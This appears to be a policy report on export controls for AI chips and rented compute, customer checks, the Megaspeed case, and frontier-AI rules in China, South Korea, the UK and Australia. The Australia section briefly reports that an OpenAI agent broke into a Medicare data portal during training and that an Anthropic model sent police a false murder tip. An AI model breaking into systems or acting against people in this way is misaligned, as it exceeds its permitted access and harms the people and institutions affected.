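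## Customer checks in chip and cloud export controls

The law already requires companies that export AI chips to investigate their buyers, with heavy penalties for getting it wrong. The rules have been much looser for companies that rent out computing power. Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips located in another country even when shipping those chips to it would have required a licence.

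### A chip sale, step by step

Suppose a Texas manufacturer wants to sell 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, to a cloud company in Malaysia for $25 million.

The manufacturer first classifies the servers. For AI chips, the classification depends mostly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

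989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into the most tightly controlled category, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Servers containing such chips have a matching category.

The manufacturer then checks both the delivery address and the location of the buyer's headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (a group the regulations call D:5, which includes China) needs a licence for these chips even if its subsidiary takes delivery in Germany. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and confirmed in May 2026 that it was still in force.

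The next step is to screen the buyer, its owners and the other parties to the sale against government lists. The most important is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for some or all American items. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended that rule in November 2025 and has extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

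If the ownership rule comes back, exporters will have to add up the shares that listed companies hold in a buyer. A buyer that is 30% owned by one listed company and 25% by another would be covered, though neither controls it. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warned that no screening tool on the market could add up ownership across lists. European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions might also forbid exporters to collect ownership information. For now, part-ownership by a listed company is mainly a reason to check the buyer more closely.

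The manufacturer also has to ask what the chips are for and who will use them, and it can't simply accept the answer. Under the export regulations, a company can "know" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and deliberately avoiding the facts can also count as knowledge.

BIS publishes a list of "red flags" to help exporters judge the answers. Typical ones are a buyer whose business doesn't fit the product, a buyer that turns down installation and servicing, and a freight company listed as the final destination. A December 2024 rule on chips added eight more, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In the Malaysian case, each server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the buyer needs a site with at least a megawatt of power. If the buyer can't name one, the manufacturer should not ship until it has an explanation.

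If the sale needs a licence, the manufacturer applies through BIS's online system. Its chances depend on which review policy applies. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS nearly always refuses, whereas case-by-case review gives the exporter a real chance. In January 2026 BIS moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists conditions that include sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and safeguards on customer identity and remote access, so exporters of these chips must vet their customers to get a licence.

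After the sale, the manufacturer files an export declaration, sends any reports the licence requires and keeps its records for five years. BIS agents may visit the buyer to check that the chips are where they should be. A company that discovers its own violation can report it voluntarily, which usually reduces the penalty. Unlike banks, exporters have no general duty to report suspicious customers they turn away, so those customers can try another seller.

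### How the November rule reaches rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told companies since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. Its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, regulates the chips in the data centre rather than declaring the rental an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a company that is based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is.

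The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Japan buys chips to serve Japanese customers and later starts renting a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. The export regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", which BIS can control.

The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts does not apply. Morrison Foerster explains that covered US chips remain subject to the control even after a foreign company builds them into its own servers.

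*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. Renting below the threshold is still mostly free of export controls. BIS also said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

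### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million TPP in total. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, would reach the threshold. The 800 H100s in the Malaysian sale total 12.6 million TPP, so the buyer would cross the threshold if it rented all of them to a Chinese customer.

This is a low threshold for training. If 760 H100s ran at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second:

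760 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17

At that rate, training a model would take a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit at one site could not train a frontier model there fast enough to be competitive.

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting at several sites, but the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that are networked to share work and data as a single whole. Two linked sites with 700 H100s each are over the threshold, although neither is alone. Separate sites are less of a worry for training, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly. A finished model can run at separate sites, since each can hold its own copy and answer its own users. BIS wants to limit both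 activities, but the threshold probably limits training much more. Morrison Foerster advised companies to comment on both the threshold and how the rule adds up computing power.

### Ownership checks and exemptions

BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate thoroughly whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls their customers, even through other companies. The check is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Chinese investor holds 30% of a Singapore startup, the data centre has to discover the stake, but the stake alone doesn't require a licence. A Chinese AI company that genuinely moved its headquarters to Singapore might avoid the control.

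The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator that sells to a reseller has to ask who the reseller's customers are. How the rule applies will depend largely on what counts as knowledge. An operator that asked and was given a convincing false answer is in a much better legal position than one that never asked.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt because BIS doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. This exemption is the hardest part of the rule to police because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and the customers most likely to use it include large internet companies that also build AI models. A data centre would have to monitor how customers use the chips, which goes well beyond checking who they are.

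The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone who isn't allowed to have them). The requirement doesn't apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. But an American cloud company that rents to Chinese customers is still subject to the data-centre control.

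These hypothetical cases show how the tests combine, assuming that none of the companies is on a government list:

| Transaction | Licence needed? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s, sold to a Chinese company's German subsidiary | Yes | Parent's headquarters |
| 800 H100s, sold to a Malaysian cloud company with only local customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
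| 800 H100s, sold to a US cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary with only European customers | No, but the exporter must report | US parent |
| The same subsidiary, renting all 800 to a Chinese AI company | Yes | Over the 12 million TPP threshold |
| 500 H100s, sold to a Japanese data centre that rents them all to a Chinese AI company | No | 7.9 million TPP, under the threshold |
| 5,000 H100s, sold to a Japanese data centre that rents them to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No | Recommender exemption |

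A Chinese group therefore needs a licence to buy eight chips in Germany but not to rent 500 in Japan. The two controls still differ widely for smaller customers, although BIS describes the new one as a "logical extension" of the old one.

Licence applications under the data-centre control get case-by-case review, so the rule doesn't ban these rentals outright. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Many of them had presumably relied on BIS's published opinions. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of those earlier arrangements "contestable".

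BIS has also warned foreign governments that if they tolerate evasion, the Commerce Department may consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status for their countries in the export control system. The warning is meant to make other governments share the work of checking, since American agents cannot inspect every data centre in South-East Asia.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

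The November rule covers exports to foreign countries and transfers within them. It apparently does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, because those chips never leave the United States. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to address such customers in January 2024, under the 2021 executive order on foreign cyberattacks.

The proposal would have required every American provider of cloud infrastructure to run a customer identification programme. The provider would first work out whether a customer was foreign. It would then collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and the IP addresses used to reach the account, and verify the customer's identity. If the customer was a company, the provider would also identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers would have had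 to follow similar procedures, and providers would have had to certify their programmes to the department every year.

A second part would have given providers 15 days to report a foreign customer they knew was training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and described the training run, including the expected amount of computation. This part was based on an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, which set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations on a single cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second.

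Egan and Heim made the fullest early case for this kind of reporting. In a 2023 paper, they proposed that cloud companies verify customers who use enough computing power to build a frontier model, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. They thought controls on rented computing could be more precise than controls on chips, because a provider can limit how much each customer uses. They also expected the scheme to close gaps in the existing export controls.

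The 2024 proposal closely followed Egan and Heim's scheme on training runs, but its identification requirement was much broader because it had no minimum size. It would have required a check on a student in Nairobi who rented one small server for an afternoon, while Egan and Heim's scheme would not. The broader requirement made some sense against hackers, who need little computing power, but most of the burden would have fallen on people who had nothing to do with frontier AI.

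The department does not appear to have finalized the proposal, so it binds nobody. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs, but the 2021 order could still support the identification rules. Congress could also act through the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House by an overwhelming majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). If it became law, BIS would still have to write the rules on checking customers.

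### The abandoned control on model weights

The export regulations briefly covered AI models themselves. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models, since anyone could already download them.

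The same rule sorted countries into three tiers for chips and certain model weights. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), countries in the first tier would be exempt from licensing, those in the second would have a presumption of approval, and those in the third, such as China, would face a presumption of denial. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply fully. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed it.

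If BIS had enforced the control, developers would mainly have had to decide which foreign data centres and partners could hold copies of their models. They would not have had to vet ordinary API customers, who never receive the weights. The Commerce Department relied on other provisions when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

One aim of the Diffusion Rule was to limit China's access to computing power in foreign data centres. This is the main purpose of the rule that replaced it, which drops the worldwide tiers and instead limits access based on who a data centre's customers are. The newer approach is less disruptive for most countries but relies much more on the data centre's own checks.

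### Megaspeed

The most prominent test of these checks is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. US officials suspect it of helping move Nvidia chips to China, while the company maintains that it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The official account comes from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

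On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. They now need a licence for every item covered by the export regulations, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing rests on a "significant risk" of diversion and does not state that any occurred. One of the seven is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips and promised to challenge the listing. The government has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

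Other claims about the case have weaker support. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on accounts from unnamed officials, that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The investigators reportedly declined a meeting, and Kessler reportedly told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce reportedly paused its work later that year at the Justice Department's request. Singapore's government says it asked for American help in September 2025 and received little.

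Nobody has established that chips reached China, so it is too early to say that the checks failed to stop smuggling. But the seventeen-month delay between the inspection and the listing was a failure, because during that time a seller that screened Megaspeed against the Entity List would have found no match. Nvidia's internal list did not legally bind other sellers. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew about this investigation because agents had visited its offices.

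The case also shows why the line between renting and shipping was hard to enforce. A cloud company in Singapore that planned to rent chips to Chinese customers, which was generally legal before November, could have placed the same order as one that planned to smuggle them, and both might have given the seller the same answer about end use. Under the new rule, large rentals to Chinese companies are themselves a reason an exporter needs a licence, so it no longer has to guess whether a buyer plans to rent out the chips or smuggle them.

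The seven listed companies include MSFusion, Speedmatrix and Swiftdata, which a search for "Megaspeed" would not find. While the ownership rule is suspended, BIS has to list each related company by name, so a new subsidiary would not automatically be covered. Listing companies also does not recover the chips they already have.

### Penalties and enforcement

The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. The fixed sum, which rises with inflation, was about $375,000 in 2025. For the $25 million sale of servers to Malaysia, the civil maximum would be $50 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting or receiving American items, which could put a chip distributor out of business.

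The government can usually impose a civil penalty without proving that the company meant to break the law. The data-centre control is harder to enforce because it applies only when a company has knowledge of the prohibited use. An exporter's emails and customer files would be important evidence of whether it had that knowledge, so careful companies have a good reason to record what they asked and what the customer answered.

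In their statement on Megaspeed, the two departments said the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. If the allegations are true, the amounts suggest that large shipments got past exporters' checks, but they don't show how many shipments the checks stopped.

The departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties across all export control cases, compared with the Biden administration. They gave no amounts or dates, so the figure is hard to interpret. In 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to the Chinese company Huawei. With that fine included, an eighteen-fold increase in total penalties would put the total under Trump above $5 billion, so the departments may have been comparing something else, such as the typical penalty per case.

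## Rules in China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia

Of these four countries, only China requires chatbot companies to identify their users. South Korea has a safety law for the largest models but has put off fines until at least January 2027. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers, and Australia has promised a law but has not yet introduced it.

### China's identity checks

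China's requirement to verify users' identities comes from the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services. Regulators issued the provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023. Their definition of "deep synthesis" includes software that generates text or holds a question-and-answer dialogue, so they cover chatbots as well as faked videos.

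Article 9 requires providers to verify each user's real identity. They can do this with a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a business registration code or the state's online identity service. They may not let unverified users publish information through the service.

A new user normally enters a mobile number and then a code sent by text message. Chinese phone companies must register every SIM card to a real person, so the police can trace the account even if the chatbot company has never seen an identity card. This check is much lighter than the passport and selfie that Anthropic requests from some users, but it applies to everyone. Like any identity check, it doesn't show what a user wants the model for.

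Another regulation, on labelling AI-generated content, has required further record-keeping since September 2025. A user can ask for output without a visible AI label, but must first accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then log who received the output and keep that log for at least six months.

### Filing a model before launch

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, also require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators treat chatbots open to the public as services of this kind.

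The provider assesses its own model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. That office reviews them, usually runs its own tests on the model, and passes the application to the national office. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model goes through a simpler local registration. The national office had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. The process is legally a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company that launches a public chatbot without filing risks an order to shut it down.

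The filing requirement has no compute threshold. It covers even a small chatbot offered to the public, but exempts models of any size that a company uses only in its own research, as well as services offered only abroad. The American state laws instead apply mainly on the basis of training compute.

The assessment follows a technical standard from February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, in groups that include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of other people's rights. No group covers chemical or biological weapons, or a model escaping its developer's control. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable:

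permitted failures = 1,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 100

A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for a filter on political or offensive content, but it would be far too high for a test of whether a model gives out instructions for making a nerve agent.

A filing gives the Cyberspace Administration of China a good deal of information, including where the training data came from and how the model performed, but very little reaches the public. The agency publishes lists of accepted services, and apps must display the model's name and filing number. Nobody has to publish a safety framework or a model report.

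China has no incident-reporting rule written for frontier models, but two general duties cover some incidents. Since November 2025, organisations that run networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents affecting those networks, generally within four hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's database, the hospital would have to report it, but the developer might not have to. The 2023 measures require a chatbot provider that discovers illegal content, or a user breaking the law, to act on it and inform the authorities, whereas no American state law requires a developer to report its customers.

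### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not foreigners using a model through a website, app, API or other online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

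The 23 are part of a wider draft revision that would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Companies can export restricted technologies with a licence, but cannot export prohibited ones. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited technologies include core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. An ordinary commercial chatbot should fall outside both descriptions.

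The controls would be lighter for open-source models. They would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, as would Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. This seems to make the first release the main point of control. A developer might need a licence to publish the weights of a new model containing restricted technology, but once the weights were public, China's export rules would no longer apply to further copies.

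The cases below are hypothetical and assume that the model contains restricted technology.

| What a Chinese developer does | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells API access to a German company | Not covered |
| Installs the model on a German customer's servers | Licence needed |
| Installs it in the developer's own data centre in Malaysia | Simplified licence |
| Publishes new weights for anyone to download | Apparently a simplified licence |
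| Helps a foreign customer run weights that are already public | Not covered, if the help involves no other restricted technology |

The draft would therefore not restrict foreigners' access to models, as the US government did in June when it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners. Commercial interest probably explains part of this, because Chinese developers have won foreign customers with low prices. China may still restrict foreign access later. AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

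The public consultation closed on 15 November. The controls remain a proposal until the final rules appear, but exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the ministry published the proposal. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't directed at any particular country.

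### Content control and catastrophic misuse

China is often said to identify users in order to control content and trace its authors, while Western governments and companies want to stop a few people from causing a catastrophe. China's identity rule fits that description well. It is part of a regulation on content, the internet regulator enforces it, and it is no stricter for more dangerous models. It also covers only services offered to the public in China, so someone abroad can download a Chinese open-weight model without showing identification. A government mainly worried about biological weapons would be unlikely to leave that gap.

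Traceability has some value against serious misuse. Someone planning an attack may hesitate to ask a chatbot for help from an account linked to their own phone, and investigators can identify the user afterwards. But people can borrow or buy phone numbers, and identifying someone after a catastrophe is much less useful than preventing it.

The contrast is much weaker for Chinese policy as a whole. The commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for its export draft, and mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which officials published in September 2025, is nonbinding guidance that discusses loss of control and the misuse of models for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. So far, China has binding rules on content but addresses catastrophic risks mostly in guidance and drafts.

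Some Western checks, too, have purposes other than preventing catastrophe. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies partly for strategic reasons, OpenAI's identity checks probably help it protect its models from copying, and the June order used nationality as its test. The clearest difference is that Western companies ask why somebody wants a capability under their trusted-access schemes, which the Chinese identity rule does not require.

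### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose training used more computing power than a threshold set by decree. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on what it has done.

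The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, but adds two conditions. The system must use the most advanced technology available, and its risks must be able to seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A model above the compute threshold might therefore fall outside the law.

The Guardian reported in January that officials accepted that no model in the world yet met the threshold. Outside estimates had already put at least one model, xAI's Grok 4, well above 10^26 operations. If those estimates were right, the law's extra conditions were excluding Grok 4. Those conditions also make it harder for a developer to know before training whether the law will apply.

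The act requires a system for handling incidents but sets no deadline for reporting each one to the government. If an agent broke into a Korean government portal, the developer would have to respond under its own procedures, but Article 32 would not require it to notify anyone within 72 hours or 15 days. Any reports go to the ministry, and the act does not require developers to publish a safety framework, as California does. Another article requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to label its output, which helps users recognise AI but gives them little information about severe risks.

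The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, about a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The ministry can fine a company that neglects Article 32 only if the company ignores an order to correct the problem. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so the earliest possible date for one is 22 January 2027. The order and the bad publicity would deter a company with billions in revenue more than the fine would.

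Foreign developers above certain sizes must appoint a representative in South Korea, so that the ministry has someone to contact. The act does not require developers to verify their users. A broad identity verification requirement could face constitutional objections. In 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that made large websites check the identity of people who posted comments, because it violated free expression.

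### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has discussed binding rules for frontier developers for years without passing any. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. Ministers had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

The United Kingdom relies instead on its AI Security Institute, a government body that the previous administration founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for ways around their safeguards. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 models.

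All of this depends on the companies' consent. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, postpone a release or make a developer fix what it finds. The government has signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are statements of intent that a company can drop. One advantage of relying on consent is that a developer may share more with testers who cannot fine it. The institute has more technical experience than most regulators, so Britain could probably set up a statutory testing scheme faster than a country starting from nothing.

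At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google and other companies voluntarily promised to publish how they assessed severe risks. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking that promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing detailed information on its safety testing. Google disagreed, and there was no regulator to decide who was right.

The UK has no incident-reporting duty specific to frontier models. Its data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a serious breach of personal data, and separate rules cover essential services such as energy and health. As in China, these duties fall mainly on the organisation that suffers the breach, so they would not have made OpenAI report an intrusion into someone else's portal. The UK also has no general duty to vet users. The Online Safety Act requires services that provide pornography, including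 AI tools that generate it, to check that users are adults, but this requirement protects children and does not address dangerous capabilities.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia had expected to rely on existing laws. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* described a plan in which regulators stayed responsible for AI harms in their own fields, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute. In July 2026 the government set up an Office of AI to write national standards, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's web page *Office of AI* focused on data centres' energy and water use and on copyright. Frontier safety became a main subject only after OpenAI disclosed in September that its agent had broken into a Medicare data portal.

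On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers. As So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them, companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- inform the government of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
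- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and technology change

None of the six requires a company to check its customers. A new regulator would enforce them with penalties that the government calls significant, though the government has given no figures. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Companies could not refuse an assessment, which would put the institute in a much stronger position than its British counterpart.

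Australia's proposed safeguards are not yet law, and the regulator will not exist until parliament creates it, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). In July the government expected to introduce the wider AI standards bill in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The definition of a frontier company is still vague. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that it means developers of the most technologically advanced models, a description that includes no numerical threshold.

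PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* is the best guide to the incident duty. It recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of incidents "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but accepting this one commits it only to considering mandatory reporting.

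A duty worded that way would be much broader than the American state laws. It would cover the Medicare breach, and probably also an Australian incident similar to the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. To avoid large numbers of trivial reports, the law will need to limit the duty to incidents that meet a minimum level of seriousness or have a link to Australian systems.

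The duty will also need a clear recipient, and the official who opens a report will need to know whom to tell. Otherwise, reporting within 72 hours will achieve little. OpenAI reported the breach by writing to a generic public inbox, according to So, and PM&C found both the timing and the method inadequate. The review also criticised the government, finding that its procedures suited malicious hacking but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one.

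OpenAI acknowledged in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so rules limited to released models might have missed it. It is unclear whether Australia can enforce duties that apply to development, because its inspectors cannot easily enter a laboratory in San Francisco. The government's main leverage is access to the Australian market. The review recommends encouraging frontier companies to do research and training in Australia, expressly to gain more leverage over them.

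The review also suggests a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it developed did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a person at the company intended the harm, which is difficult when an agent acts without instructions. Reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. The offence's effect would depend heavily on what courts accepted as reasonable steps, and they would probably consider a published safety framework when deciding.

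### The three duties in each country

| Country | Risk disclosure | Incident reporting | User vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Law: assessment and filing before a public launch, with little made public | Law, but only general cybersecurity rules and reports of illegal content or use | Law: real identity for all users, with no check on purpose |
| South Korea | Law: reports to the ministry on the largest models, with fines deferred until at least 22 January 2027 | Law requires a system for handling incidents, with no deadline for reporting each one | Absent |
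| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Absent for frontier models; general rules on data breaches and essential services apply | Absent, apart from age checks for pornography |
| Australia | Proposed | Proposed | Absent from the proposal |

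## How the regimes compare for the same customer

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a US licence to buy even one server of advanced AI chips, but US law does not prohibit it from downloading a powerful American model. The rules differ in what they control and whom they make responsible.

A hypothetical software company in Singapore is wholly owned by a parent headquartered in Shenzhen. Neither company is on a US government list. The subsidiary wants to buy chips, rent computing power in Malaysia, use a restricted American model through its API, and download an American open-weight model.

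### Buying chips

The subsidiary orders eight servers, with 64 Nvidia H100 chips in total, from an American manufacturer for $2 million. The manufacturer has to find out who owns the buyer, screen both companies against government lists, and ask what the servers are for and where they will run. It then needs a licence from BIS because the parent has its headquarters in China. Since November, sales to most buyers in Singapore have needed one anyway.

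In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this headquarters rule for sellers and referred them to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

If the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the application under its January 2026 policy for chips such as the H200, it also requires a list of the buyer's remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

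The manufacturer must file an export declaration and keep its records for five years. Selling without a licence could bring a civil penalty of up to $4 million (twice the price), and a wilful violation could also lead to prison.

If the subsidiary buys from a Singaporean reseller instead, the reseller needs the licence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the manufacturer is liable only if it knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. Telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for would not protect the manufacturer.

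### Renting computing power in Malaysia

The subsidiary next asks a Malaysian data centre for 1,000 H100s. Together the chips total 15.8 million TPP, above the November rule's threshold of 12 million. If the chips are already at the data centre, the operator needs the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export.

The operator must check who owns the subsidiary and add up the computing power it supplies to all customers based in China and the other countries the rule covers. A small rental could therefore exceed the threshold when combined with another Chinese customer's.

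The maximum fine is harder to predict than for a sale, because the "value of the transaction" could mean the rent or the value of the chips. At the price in the first example, 1,000 chips are worth about $31 million, so using their value would allow a penalty of over $60 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened to put foreigners who help evade the rule on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

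If the subsidiary rents only 500 chips and the data centre has no similar customers, the rule requires no licence. An older restriction could still apply. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Americans who provide services for training a model for a company based in China may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

### Using a restricted model through an API

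No standing US rule requires a licence or an ownership check for this customer, so access depends on the developer. Anthropic would refuse, because it bars majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. OpenAI might accept the subsidiary as an ordinary customer, but would still ask about its work before giving it access to the most permissive cybersecurity models.

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military, but the list mainly restricts what the Pentagon itself can buy. The sales were apparently legal. Google said its terms for Singapore ban distillation, while OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned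 companies in places where it can enforce its protections.

A developer does not have to report an approval or a refusal to the government, so a customer that one company turns down can try another. A developer that approves the subsidiary by mistake breaks no export rule unless BIS has sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, in which case it could face export penalties. It could also face a penalty in California if its safety framework promised to refuse such customers.

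If the subsidiary uses the model through a cloud company, the developer may never see its requests. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that requests made to Claude through Amazon's service go to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer.

### Downloading an open-weight model

Nobody has to check who downloads an open-weight model. The model needs no export licence either, because the short-lived US control on model weights covered only closed models.

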